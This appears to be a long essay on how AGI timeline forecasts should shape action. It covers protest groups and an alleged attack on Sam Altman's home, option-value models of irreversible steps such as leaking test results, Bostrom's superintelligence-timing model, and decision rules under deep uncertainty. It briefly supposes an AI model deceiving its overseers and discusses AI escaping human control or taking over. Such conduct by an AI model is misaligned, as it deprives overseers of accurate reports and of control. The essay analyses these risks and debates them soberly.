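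Stop AI said it had always been nonviolent and had removed both its founders in 2025. It also told Goldman that Moreno-Gama had once joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him it would, he stopped posting.

PauseAI and Stop AI both argue that peaceful campaigns make violence less likely. PauseAI warns that without organized movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, wants to give people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody hears about it when someone joins a protest instead of hurting someone. Moreno-Gama, however, had found both groups before he allegedly attacked Altman's home.

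### Elmore's case against deadline panic

Elmore has also argued, in several posts to fellow advocates, that panic about deadlines makes people worse at preventing a catastrophe. New volunteers at PauseAI US often lose patience with protests, which start small and need a lot of cooperation. They would rather make a video that might go viral within days. When she defends a strategy that takes several years longer, they tell her she isn't taking the danger seriously. She suspects that many repeat "three years" to themselves because it would mean the strain ends soon, whether they succeed or die.

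She thinks such people also miscalculate by treating work as worthless unless they finish it before AGI arrives. They abandon projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster and usually worse. Suppose a local group achieves one unit of good in its first year, two in its second and so on, while an online campaign achieves two units every year. Both have achieved six units after three years, but after six years the group has achieved 21 and the campaign 12. If AGI has a 15% chance of arriving each year and makes all later work worthless, the expected totals over six years are about 10.7 for the group and 7.1 for the campaign. The campaign is better only for someone who expects AGI in less than three years or doubts that the group would grow.

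Elmore says her estimate of the chance of extinction or something comparably bad rose from 20–40% in 2023 to around 60%, mainly because she had felt scared and powerless every day. She thinks a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a pause, so advocates gain little by frightening themselves into higher estimates or arguing about whether AGI is five or seven years away.

Other advocates replied that dates affect strategy. If the most important decisions will come before January 2029, campaigners need allies in the current administration, whereas a later date would give them more reason to work with whoever might win the next election. Elmore accepts that people may need forecasts to plan their careers. Her argument is strongest against changing course with every new model, because a movement takes years to build and forecasts can change several times a year.

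### Is talk of doom the problem?

Some critics object to the warnings themselves. After Coxon's resignation, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction gives executives a convenient way to avoid addressing the harm AI already does. She found the timing of the warnings suspicious because bipartisan opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing. She added that the people who profit from AI are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too.

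In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball asks why a junior researcher's posts caused such alarm when others had made the same claims for years. He answers that the industry has taught the public to see its members as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. Journalists therefore assumed that Coxon and Hubinger must know best and hardly examined where their beliefs came from. Ball thinks critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

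Ball is right that building a model does not make someone an expert on human extinction. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and he gave no calculation for it. But a flawed discussion of a danger does not show that the danger is small, so the probabilities still need debate. Lennard's objection applies better to executives who keep building than to Coxon, who gave up money to leave. Politicians can address both present and future harms, as Bernie Sanders has done by sponsoring bills against both data centers and superintelligence.

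Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who follows both protest groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalize "young, anxious followers", even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies extremism against technology, warned against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy machines. He thinks ignoring the first group breeds resentment and may push a few people towards the second. Another commentator, in a report carried by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO, called it "not unusual" for movements to produce a radical flank.

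PauseAI answers that concern about AI is widespread among leading researchers and that critics were using one man's alleged crime to discredit lawful campaigning. If the danger is real, people need to hear about it even though a few may react badly, just as doctors warn of an epidemic even though some people will panic. This reasoning justifies honest warnings but not exaggerated ones. Presenting a 10% risk as near-certain death within three years makes people more afraid without informing them any better about the danger.

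### How much did the date matter?

The best evidence comes from people who shared a belief but acted differently. Coxon and Hubinger both took extinction seriously, worked for Anthropic and thought it was sincerely trying, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. They may have disagreed about whether someone inside the company could still reduce the danger, or about how much responsibility an employee bears for it. A shared belief that time is short could support either decision, because it makes the work at the company more urgent but also makes contributing to the race harder to justify.

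Timelines probably mattered most for Coxon and Kokotajlo. Both objected to how companies would behave as they approached superintelligence, and neither would have had much reason to leave so soon if he had expected it in 2070. Reichstadter's history of civil disobedience explains his tactics better than timelines do, although urgency may explain why he took up AI as a cause. The evidence that timelines mattered is weakest in the violent cases. Kirchner has not explained his actions, and Moreno-Gama's alleged writings express both a fear of extinction and a sense that it is near, but his lawyer attributes his actions to psychosis.

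Violence is also extremely rare among people who expect advanced AI soon. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, 49% of US adults, equivalent to about 130 million people, expected expert-level AI within two years. Most of them presumably did not expect it to kill them, so a fairer comparison would count only people who fear extinction within a few years. Nobody has counted this group, but it includes many AI researchers and much of the safety movement, and nearly all of its members have kept to letters, research, lobbying and lawful protest.

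The rate of violence may be higher among the most alarmed. Kirchner and Moreno-Gama had both spent time on PauseAI's chat server, a far smaller community than the American public. But the server attracts people who are already frightened, so their presence there does not show that it made them more dangerous. Two cases, one of them a reported threat, are too few to show whether believing in short timelines raises the risk of violence, or by how much.

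## When does a shorter deadline make an irreversible step worth taking?

The engineer who thinks she has seen a model deceive its overseers can leak the test results now, or wait until she knows more and risk being too late. Economists worked out how to compare such choices in the 1970s while studying whether to develop wild land. People who leave a valley alone can still build there if they later find that few care about it, but if they build and then learn that it was precious, they can't get it back. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will build too readily. The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion that year and called the extra benefit of preservation "option value".

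Keeping a choice open is sometimes worth nothing. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, point out that new information has no value if it teaches the decision-maker nothing or arrives too late for her to act on it. A short timeline makes it more likely that the information will come too late.

### A worked example

Suppose the danger the engineer fears is real with probability p. Leaking does harm K whether or not she is right, because she loses her career and a rival learns something useful. If the danger is real, the leak prevents a loss of B. If she waits two years, she will learn whether the danger is real, but with probability q AGI arrives first and a leak can no longer help.

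Acting now is worth pB − K. If she waits, she leaks only if the danger is real and there is still time, so waiting is worth (1 − q)p(B − K). Compared with acting now, waiting saves her K whenever the alarm is false, a gain of (1 − p)K on average. It also loses B − K whenever the danger is real and AGI comes first, an average loss of qp(B − K). She should act now if the loss is larger than the gain, which means

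q > K(1 − p) / [p(B − K)]

Let B be 100, K be 20 and p be 40%. Acting now is worth 20. Waiting is worth 32 if q, the chance of AGI arriving first, is zero, but only 16 if q is 50%. The two options are worth the same when q is 37.5%. If the hazard is constant, a 37.5% chance over two years is about 21% a year, which gives a median arrival date just under three years away.

| Chance that the danger is real | Act now if the chance of AGI within two years is above | Equivalent yearly hazard | Equivalent median |
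|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Never | – | – |
| 30% | 58% | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 40% | 37.5% | 21% | 2.9 years |
| 60% | 17% | 9% | 7.6 years |
| 80% | 6% | 3% | 21 years |

The answer depends heavily on how likely the danger is to be real. If the engineer puts that chance at 80%, she should act now even if she expects AGI in twenty years. At 20%, she should not act now on any timeline, because the step averts an average loss of 20, the same as the loss it causes. With a hazard of 15% a year, as in Greenblatt's forecast, she should act now only if she puts the chance above about 47%.

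These figures assume the leak will avert the harm. If it has only a 50% chance of doing so, B is effectively 50, and at p = 40% leaking now is not justified on any timeline.

Economists have found the same limit in more elaborate models. *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, applies option value to business. A firm that builds a factory today gives up the chance to see next year's prices first, so the expected profit has to exceed the cost by enough to make up for losing that chance. Pindyck's *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998) extends the reasoning to a government that can pay once to stop emissions for good, while the harm from pollution rises and falls unpredictably. If that harm typically changes by 20% a year without any trend, and the discount rate is 4%, his formula implies that the government should wait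 until the harm is twice the level at which benefits equal costs.

Suppose there is also a 15% chance each year that the government loses its ability to act. The required multiple then falls from 2 to about 1.4. A higher annual chance brings the multiple closer to 1 but never below it. Even when a deadline removes the benefit of waiting, the step must still be expected to save at least as much as it costs.

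### Weaker evidence and softer steps

If the engineer would learn nothing in two years, she has no reason to wait, because she would face the same choice with the same probabilities, except that it might be too late. At p = 40% she should act now if there is any chance of AGI arriving first.

Most real evidence is somewhere between conclusive and useless. Suppose that after two years she gets a test result that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the danger is real, and she leaks only if the result indicates danger. If there is no risk of being too late, waiting is then worth 23.2 instead of 32. The break-even chance of AGI within two years falls from 37.5% to about 14%, and the equivalent median rises from three years to about nine. People who distrust safety tests therefore have a reason to act even when their timelines are much longer than those of people who trust the tests.

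The decision also depends on how quickly the evidence arrives. If she could learn the truth for certain in six months, she should act now only if her median were under about nine months. At p = 40%, the break-even median is always about 1.5 times as long as it takes to learn the truth.

A legislature can lift a ban, whereas a leak is permanent. Suppose a government faces the same costs and probabilities, but can recover half the cost of a ban if the alarm proves false. The break-even q then halves to about 19%, which corresponds to a median timeline of almost seven years. Even at p = 20%, where no timeline would justify an irreversible ban, the government should act if its median is under two years. If it could recover the whole cost after a false alarm, it should act at once on any timeline. So people with quite long timelines can reasonably support a pause that is easy to lift.

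The engineer also expects to lose access to the results before AGI arrives. Suppose this raises q, her chance of being too late, to 50%. She could arrange to keep her access, which would lower q to 20% but subtract 3 from the value of waiting. Preparing and then waiting is worth 0.8 × 32 − 3 = 22.6, more than leaking now (20) or simply waiting (16). It is therefore worth looking for an easy way to keep the choice open longer before choosing between an irreversible step and doing nothing.

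### Two kinds of irreversibility

The harm that an irreversible step averts may be irreversible too. Pindyck writes that the two kinds of irreversibility "work in opposite directions". A power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to clean its smoke, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to act early. Pommeret and Prieur describe the same conflict in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*. Which reason is stronger depends on how large each irreversibility is and on what people expect to learn.

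Fisher and Hanemann studied cases where inaction is irreversible. When sewage pollutes a lake, trout may die out and another fish may take their place, so the trout don't return even after the water is clean. They call a period "critical" if failing to act in it means acting later could never be worthwhile. In a critical period, the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for acting, because only people who have acted will still have a choice when the information arrives.

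If there will be another chance to act, the prospect of learning more could favor either acting now or waiting. Someone who calls for an AI ban this year because AGI is three years away has not shown that the ban must happen this year. A ban next year might work just as well, and legislators would know more by then. The advocate also needs a reason why next year would be too late, such as a company being about to publish a dangerous model's weights.

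Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish what people could physically reverse from what they would ever find worth reversing. The owner of a steel mill could convert it into a bowling alley, but may never have a good reason to. Similarly, a government might be physically able to switch off an AGI but never do so, because by then hospitals, banks and the army depend on it.

Acting can also change what people learn. A pause helps if people need time to study the models they already have, but it delays the information they are waiting for if they can find out how dangerous AI is only by building more capable models. Fisher and Hanemann left this effect out of their model because they thought it would differ from case to case.

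### Why one forecast supports opposite steps

Building AGI is itself irreversible. Once it exists, others know that it is possible and may copy it, and if it escapes human control, it may be impossible to stop. The basic option-value argument for going slowly is that waiting preserves the choice of whether to build AGI.

Delay can also do permanent damage. If a hostile government builds AGI first, its rivals may never catch up. People who die of cancer while others wait for safer AI can't benefit from it. Someone who worries most about these losses sees building AGI quickly as the way to preserve options.

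Shorter timelines can make people more willing to take drastic steps in opposite directions. Suppose two officials both see a 30% chance of AGI within two years. One thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI built in a hurry would be catastrophic, and wants a ban. The other thinks there is a 50% chance that a hostile rival would win the race and use AGI to dominate everyone else, and wants a crash program. Each gives their own step a cost of 20 and a benefit of 100 if they are right about the danger. At p = 50%, the break-even q is 25%, so both think they should act now. If new evidence lowered the chance of AGI within two years to 10%, both would prefer to wait.

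An official who took both dangers seriously would be slower to act. Suppose a ban made a rival's victory 15 percentage points more likely, and that victory would be as bad as the catastrophe the ban averts. The loss from the ban would then be 35 instead of 20, and the break-even q would rise from 25% to 54%. A crash program that made an accident 15 points more likely would have the same higher break-even q. The rival's response to either step would complicate the calculation further.

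### Bostrom's risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the most detailed argument for building superintelligence despite the danger, which Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, did much to publicize. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether, and when, to have a risky operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure disease and aging.

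Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a "person-affecting" view. He assumes that these people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below 97%. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, for 60 in total, x would have to be below 33%.

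A more realistic model lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and P(t) the chance of catastrophe if people launch at time t. They can expect

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − P(t))/m₁

more years of life. The first term counts the years they live before the launch, and the second counts the years afterwards for those who survive both the wait and the launch. If safety work reduces P at a continuous rate r, life expectancy is highest when people launch as soon as P has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

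Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. Another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four in five of them would otherwise have survived the launch, so the benefit and harm of waiting would roughly cancel out. Under the formula, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%, about eight months from now.

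The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| How much the risk falls each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

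In the model, the best wait before launch is short when safety research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often when it is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. With safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a 50% risk of killing everyone.

That recommendation depends heavily on how much people value life centuries from now. When Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year, the best wait in that case rises from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would be twice as good as life today, the best wait falls back to zero. He concludes that long waits are best only in unusual conditions, but those conditions include high risk and slow safety research, which is roughly what many advocates of a ban believe we face.

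The model's constant death rate of 1 in 40 is also too high for a short wait. It would mean about 200 million deaths a year, whereas the actual number is about 62 million (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.75% of the population. Most people who have 40 years left are in little danger of dying next year. With a death rate of 0.75%, the same formula gives the best time to launch as when the risk has fallen to about 6%. Starting from a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, this takes about 11 years instead of eight months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because death rates among people alive today will rise as they age, but still far longer than eight months.

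### If AGI comes sooner, should the pause be longer?

Bostrom next separates the time before anyone can build AGI from any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. In one set of scenarios, research reduces the risk by 5% a year before AGI is possible. Once AGI is possible, the annual rate is 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. The table gives the best length for the pause.

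| Years until AGI is possible | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 4 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | 4 months | 11 months | 1.3 years |

In these scenarios, the best pause is never shorter when AGI arrives sooner, and it is often longer. If AGI arrives soon, researchers will have had less time to make it safe, so more safety work will remain once it is built. Someone who accepts this model and moves their AGI forecast from 2046 to 2031 should therefore become more willing to pause before deployment.

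But the model also supports getting to AGI quickly. If people could skip the five years of waiting in the second row, they should do so at a risk of 20% or 50%, and then pause for 1.3 years. At 80% they should not speed up at all. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The approach depends on the burst of safety progress he expects once the system exists, and the rate of 70% a year for that progress is an assumption. If researchers learned no faster once AGI existed, there would be much less reason to hurry.

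In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly during the pause. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing leaves people better off in both cases, provided they let the results change their decision.

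Bostrom warns that a real pause could backfire. If it comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Developers may move to less careful countries or into secret military programs. Computing hardware may improve in the meantime and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. A ban meant to be temporary and reversible could also become permanent, especially if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

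He is most favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Anthropic promises something similar in its revised policy if it is clearly ahead. But he estimates that the current lead is a few months at most, which is shorter than many of the pauses that are optimal in his model.

### People who don't exist yet

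The model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent from living. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, called this kind of indifference "deeply sociopathic". He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably be extinct. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than long, pleasant lives, because they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

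Bostrom replied that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible ethics, and that he wanted to work out what it implies by itself. He took the opposite approach in earlier work, arguing in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

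Another reader reran the model to test how much this matters, using people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. These people could still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk of extinction would fall from 18.6% to about 6%. Every wait in the original table became at least four years. So a small concern for the future overturns the advice to launch almost immediately. The reader also found a misprint in the paper. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31 years, not 14.

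If only humanity's survival mattered, the wait would be longer still. Delay would be justified as long as each extra year of research lowered the risk of extinction from the launch by more than that year's risk of extinction from other causes. If the launch risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, and other causes carried a 0.1% yearly risk, it would be worth waiting about 29 years.

The model also has the troubling implication that a launch would be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40 years. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only what happens to average life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral differences between killing people in a lottery and allowing technology to advance.

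Other readers doubted that everyone would share the benefits. If only 1% of survivors got the 1,400 years and the others kept their 40, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to about 25%. Some feared outcomes worse than death, in which a few powerful people used superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. The model doesn't include such outcomes, and adding them would favor waiting if further research made them less likely.

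Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the paper in support of racing ahead, despite its caveats. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized it in his newsletter *Import AI 445* as saying that superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". He added in the next line that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

### Other routes to a longer life

The case for hurrying is strongest if superintelligence is the only way for people alive today to avoid dying of old age. Several LessWrong readers thought medical researchers might find another way within decades, perhaps with the help of narrower AI. Others suggested preserving people's brains at death so that later, safer technology might revive them.

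Bostrom accepts that effective anti-aging treatments would justify a much longer wait. In one of his scenarios, AGI is already possible and the death rate from other causes falls to 1 in 1,400 a year at the start of the pause. The best pause then rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years with a 50% risk, and from 6.3 to 18 years with an 80% risk. The effect is larger in his simpler model, which does not discount the future. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in that model rises from eight months to more than 15 years when ordinary medicine gives people 200 more years instead of 40.

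But Bostrom does not estimate how likely such treatments are, and one reader complained that the paper models the speed of safety research in great detail but omits this probability. If people became confident that the treatments would arrive within five years, most could expect to live long enough to wait for safer AI. Bostrom replied that longevity research has been slow, and that very few people sign up for brain preservation although it may already work. He hopes that AI will speed up medicine before it reaches superintelligence, which he sees as another reason to pause late.

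## How should one act when unsure how much time is left?

If the engineer knew the chance that AGI will arrive before she learns more, she could decide whether to leak by comparing two numbers. She doesn't know it, and forecasters keep changing their estimates. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, published in April, Greenblatt (2026) almost doubled his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, to a bit below 30%. He added that his guesses were unstable.

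Some people plan as if time is short, even though they think it may well not be. They argue from leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be true.

### Why plan for the early dates?

In a comment on an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, Greenblatt argued that work on AI safety achieves more if AGI comes early, because few people are working on the problem yet and the danger is greater. He added that researchers can aim their work better when less will have changed by the time it matters, and he suspects that people think more clearly about events that are close. He thinks most work aimed at an early AGI will still be useful if AGI takes longer than expected, while work designed for a late arrival is less likely to help if AGI comes early.

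Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives two reasons to plan for short timelines. Someone who prepares for AGI in 2028 and is wrong still has time to change plans, while someone who prepares for 2045 and is wrong may not. And if AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe overall, most of the danger may come from early arrival. Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving early, 40% in a middle period and 30% late, and the chance of catastrophe in each case is 30%, 10% and 5% respectively. The overall risk is then 14.5%, and early arrival accounts for 62% of it.

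Delaney notes that a pessimist could draw the opposite conclusion, because someone who thinks early AGI would almost certainly be fatal may do more good by preparing for a late arrival, when disaster might still be avoided. Delaney finds the case for short timelines slightly stronger, and suggests planning for the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. Greenblatt's figures of 25% by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031 would put that date in early 2029.

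*Timelines to what?*, the Multiplier essay that reported those figures, also estimates leverage. Its author, Trevor Levin, multiplies the value of work by three if it concerns the period before 2029, by one if it concerns 2029 to 2036, and by a third if it concerns later years. He adapted these multipliers from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and says they could be totally wrong.

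Levin considers someone who could start a policy job now or first spend two years on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Greenblatt places 15% of the important decisions before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. With no extra weight on the years before 2029, starting now scores 15 + 45 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × 45 = 63. If those years count three times as much, starting now scores 90. Any multiplier above 1.2 favors starting now, so the exact value hardly matters here.

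### What success would be worth

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor had already challenged the argument in January, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They agree that the 2027 world is the most neglected and dangerous, but later dates give people more time to understand the problem and gather resources. The effective altruism community, which does much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If it grew by 15% a year, it would be three times as large in 2035 as in 2027.

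Their less familiar point is that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future that follows, and that the value of that future may also depend on when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives suddenly in 2027, a handful of people could more easily seize power. If it arrives in 2045, China is more likely to be in the lead, which they think would also raise the risk of concentrated power. Each of them guessed four probabilities: that extreme concentration of power is avoided, that other catastrophes are avoided, that the people in charge have good enough values, and that those people don't go astray later. Multiplying the four gives an estimate of the value of a future without an AI takeover, on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible.

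| Whose estimate | Automation by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill and Taylor both rate 2035 highest, Taylor by 29% over 2027 and MacAskill by 54%. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. They think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well achieve the larger reduction. Funders probably can't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so little time. For work that would improve the future if no takeover happens, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for even later dates, when a takeover is less likely.

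The estimates are rough. Taylor's estimate for 2027 is almost five times MacAskill's, and they admit they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which would narrow the gap between 2035 and 2045. But the reasoning does not depend on these figures. If Levin's multiplier of 3 covers only how much risk someone can reduce, including the value of the future lowers it to between 2 and 2.3, which still favors early dates, but by less.

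### Planning for a wide range of dates

In his essay, Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He forecasts when AI will be capable of taking over the world if it had the wrong goals, and will also be doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range is three to 100 years.

Forecasters known for short timelines also give wide ranges of dates. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at almost all cognitive tasks was 2030. But he gave it a 28% chance of arriving in the then-current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later than that. By his estimates, anyone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

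Ord thinks officials tend to make two mistakes. They may use uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or they may wait for the experts to agree, which will probably happen only when it is too late for anything but a crude response.

The world may also look very different if AGI comes late. In 2028 the president and most leading companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035 a stock market crash could have bankrupted some of those companies, and American export controls could have helped China by pushing it to build its own chip industry. Ord therefore advises people to be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now. He also warns them against making statements that would discredit them if AGI took longer.

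Slow projects lose less value than people often assume. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. With Greenblatt's even odds, it would keep 50%. Both figures fall if work counts for more when AGI comes soon. Suppose it counts three times as much when AGI comes within five years. On Ord's odds, the book is then worth 57% as much as equally good work that pays off immediately, and on Greenblatt's it is worth 25% as much. A book twice as good as the quicker alternative would still be the better choice on Ord's odds, but not on Greenblatt's.

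Vladimir Nesov thinks such calculations are too pessimistic about research. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, he argues that people could give an unfinished research agenda to capable AI systems, giving them a better starting point than their own judgment.

Ord wants governments and academics to prepare more for AGI arriving early, but suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be neglecting the possibility that it arrives later. Greenblatt disagrees with him about the people in AI safety. But both are discussing how people should spend their time, which people can usually change if they choose badly.

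### Counting leverage twice

Leverage can seriously mislead someone considering a drastic step. Multiplying each of the same probabilities (30%, 40% and 30%) by Levin's leverage for that period, then dividing each product by the sum of all three, gives a set of decision weights.

| When AGI arrives | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Decision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 3 | 0.9 | 64% |
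| Middle | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 29% |
| Late | 30% | 1/3 | 0.1 | 7% |

A researcher could reasonably use these weights to decide which scenario to work on. But the weights are not probabilities, and someone who gets used to acting as if AGI will come early may forget that.

Suppose a drastic step does 10 units of good if AGI comes early and 8 units of harm if it doesn't. With a 30% chance of early AGI, its expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6, so it does more harm than good on average. With the decision weights, the same step appears to be worth 0.643 × 10 − 0.357 × 8, or about +3.6.

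The second calculation counts leverage twice. The early-case benefit is as high as 10 units partly because actions matter more there, so the payoff already includes leverage. The weights then triple that benefit and cut the late-case harm to a third. But if a government wrecks an industry or starts a war over a false alarm, the harm to the victims is no smaller because AGI arrives in 2045. With these payoffs, the step is worth taking only if the probability of early arrival is above 44%.

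People can avoid the mistake by checking what their payoffs measure. If they are comparing hours of work or dollars, they still need to account for leverage to work out how much good each would do. If they have already estimated the results, they should weight them by ordinary probabilities. Greenblatt does not make this mistake, because his argument is about what to work on. In another comment, he says he is much less likely to take actions that could do a lot of harm relative to their benefits.

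### What if nobody trusts the probabilities?

So far we have treated the 30% as a usable number, but under deep uncertainty people cannot agree on, or trust, any single probability distribution. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) warns that policymakers who rely on contested forecasts either reach no agreement or become overconfident in plans that fail if the forecasts are wrong.

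Several decision rules need either no probabilities or only imprecise ones. To compare them, suppose early AGI would do 100 units of damage if the government did nothing, and later AGI would do none. The government can take the same drastic step as before, or it can make minor preparations that avert 5 units of damage if AGI comes early and do 1 unit of damage if it doesn't.

| Option | Early AGI | Middle or late AGI | Expected result at 30% early | Largest regret |
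|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 | −30 | 10 |
| Take the drastic step | −90 | −8 | −32.6 | 8 |
| Prepare | −95 | −1 | −29.2 | 5 |

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed judging each option by its worst possible result. That rule favors the drastic step, because its worst result is −90 and the alternatives' are −95 and −100. It would favor that step even if early AGI had a one in a million chance, which is hard to accept. The rule also depends on which disasters people think to include. Someone could use it to support a ban, and an official whose worst case is a hostile country getting AGI first could use it to reject the same ban.

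Leonard Savage, another statistician, suggested choosing the option with the smallest possible maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best one available. The maximum regret is 10 for doing nothing, 8 for the drastic step and 5 for preparing, so the rule favors preparing. If nobody had thought of preparing, the same rule would have favored the drastic step over doing nothing.

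Analysts who use robust decision-making, a method that RAND researchers helped develop, test each strategy in hundreds of plausible futures rather than judging it by one worst case. They find where each strategy fails and try to improve it. They look for strategies that do acceptably well in most of those futures, even if another would be better in some. In this example, preparing is the best option whenever the chance of early AGI is between 17% and 58%. Two officials who put it at 20% and 50% could therefore agree to prepare without settling their disagreement. An official whose estimate rose from 15% to 30%, as Greenblatt's did in April, should start preparing, but the drastic step would still be far from justified.

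Greenblatt is skeptical of a stricter rule that allows an action only if it looks beneficial across the whole range of reasonable probabilities. He points out that an honest range would often run from almost 0 to almost 1, so people who followed the rule would never do anything. In this example, even the cheap preparations would fail the test, because they aren't worth making if the chance of early AGI is below 17%. He would rather use his best estimate, allow for the possibility that his model is wrong, and be careful when the downside is large. That method would probably lead to preparing here too.

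A government can also plan to change its policy as it learns more. In an adaptive plan, officials choose a first step, decide which signs to watch for and agree on how they will respond to them. Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach because it does not require officials to agree on when AGI will arrive. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends something similar for public agencies, with rules that work under several possible paths for AI to 2030.

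### Steps that are useful on any timeline

In March 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic described his own difficulty with such planning. Clark (2025), in *What if the timelines are correct?*, lists policies he had supported because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040:

- independent testing and measurement of AI systems;
- better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy;
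- investment in chip factories and electricity;
- stronger security at the leading AI companies.

He called these "no regret" actions, but he increasingly worried that powerful AI might arrive in late 2026 or 2027. In that case, he thought, these actions would almost certainly not be enough.

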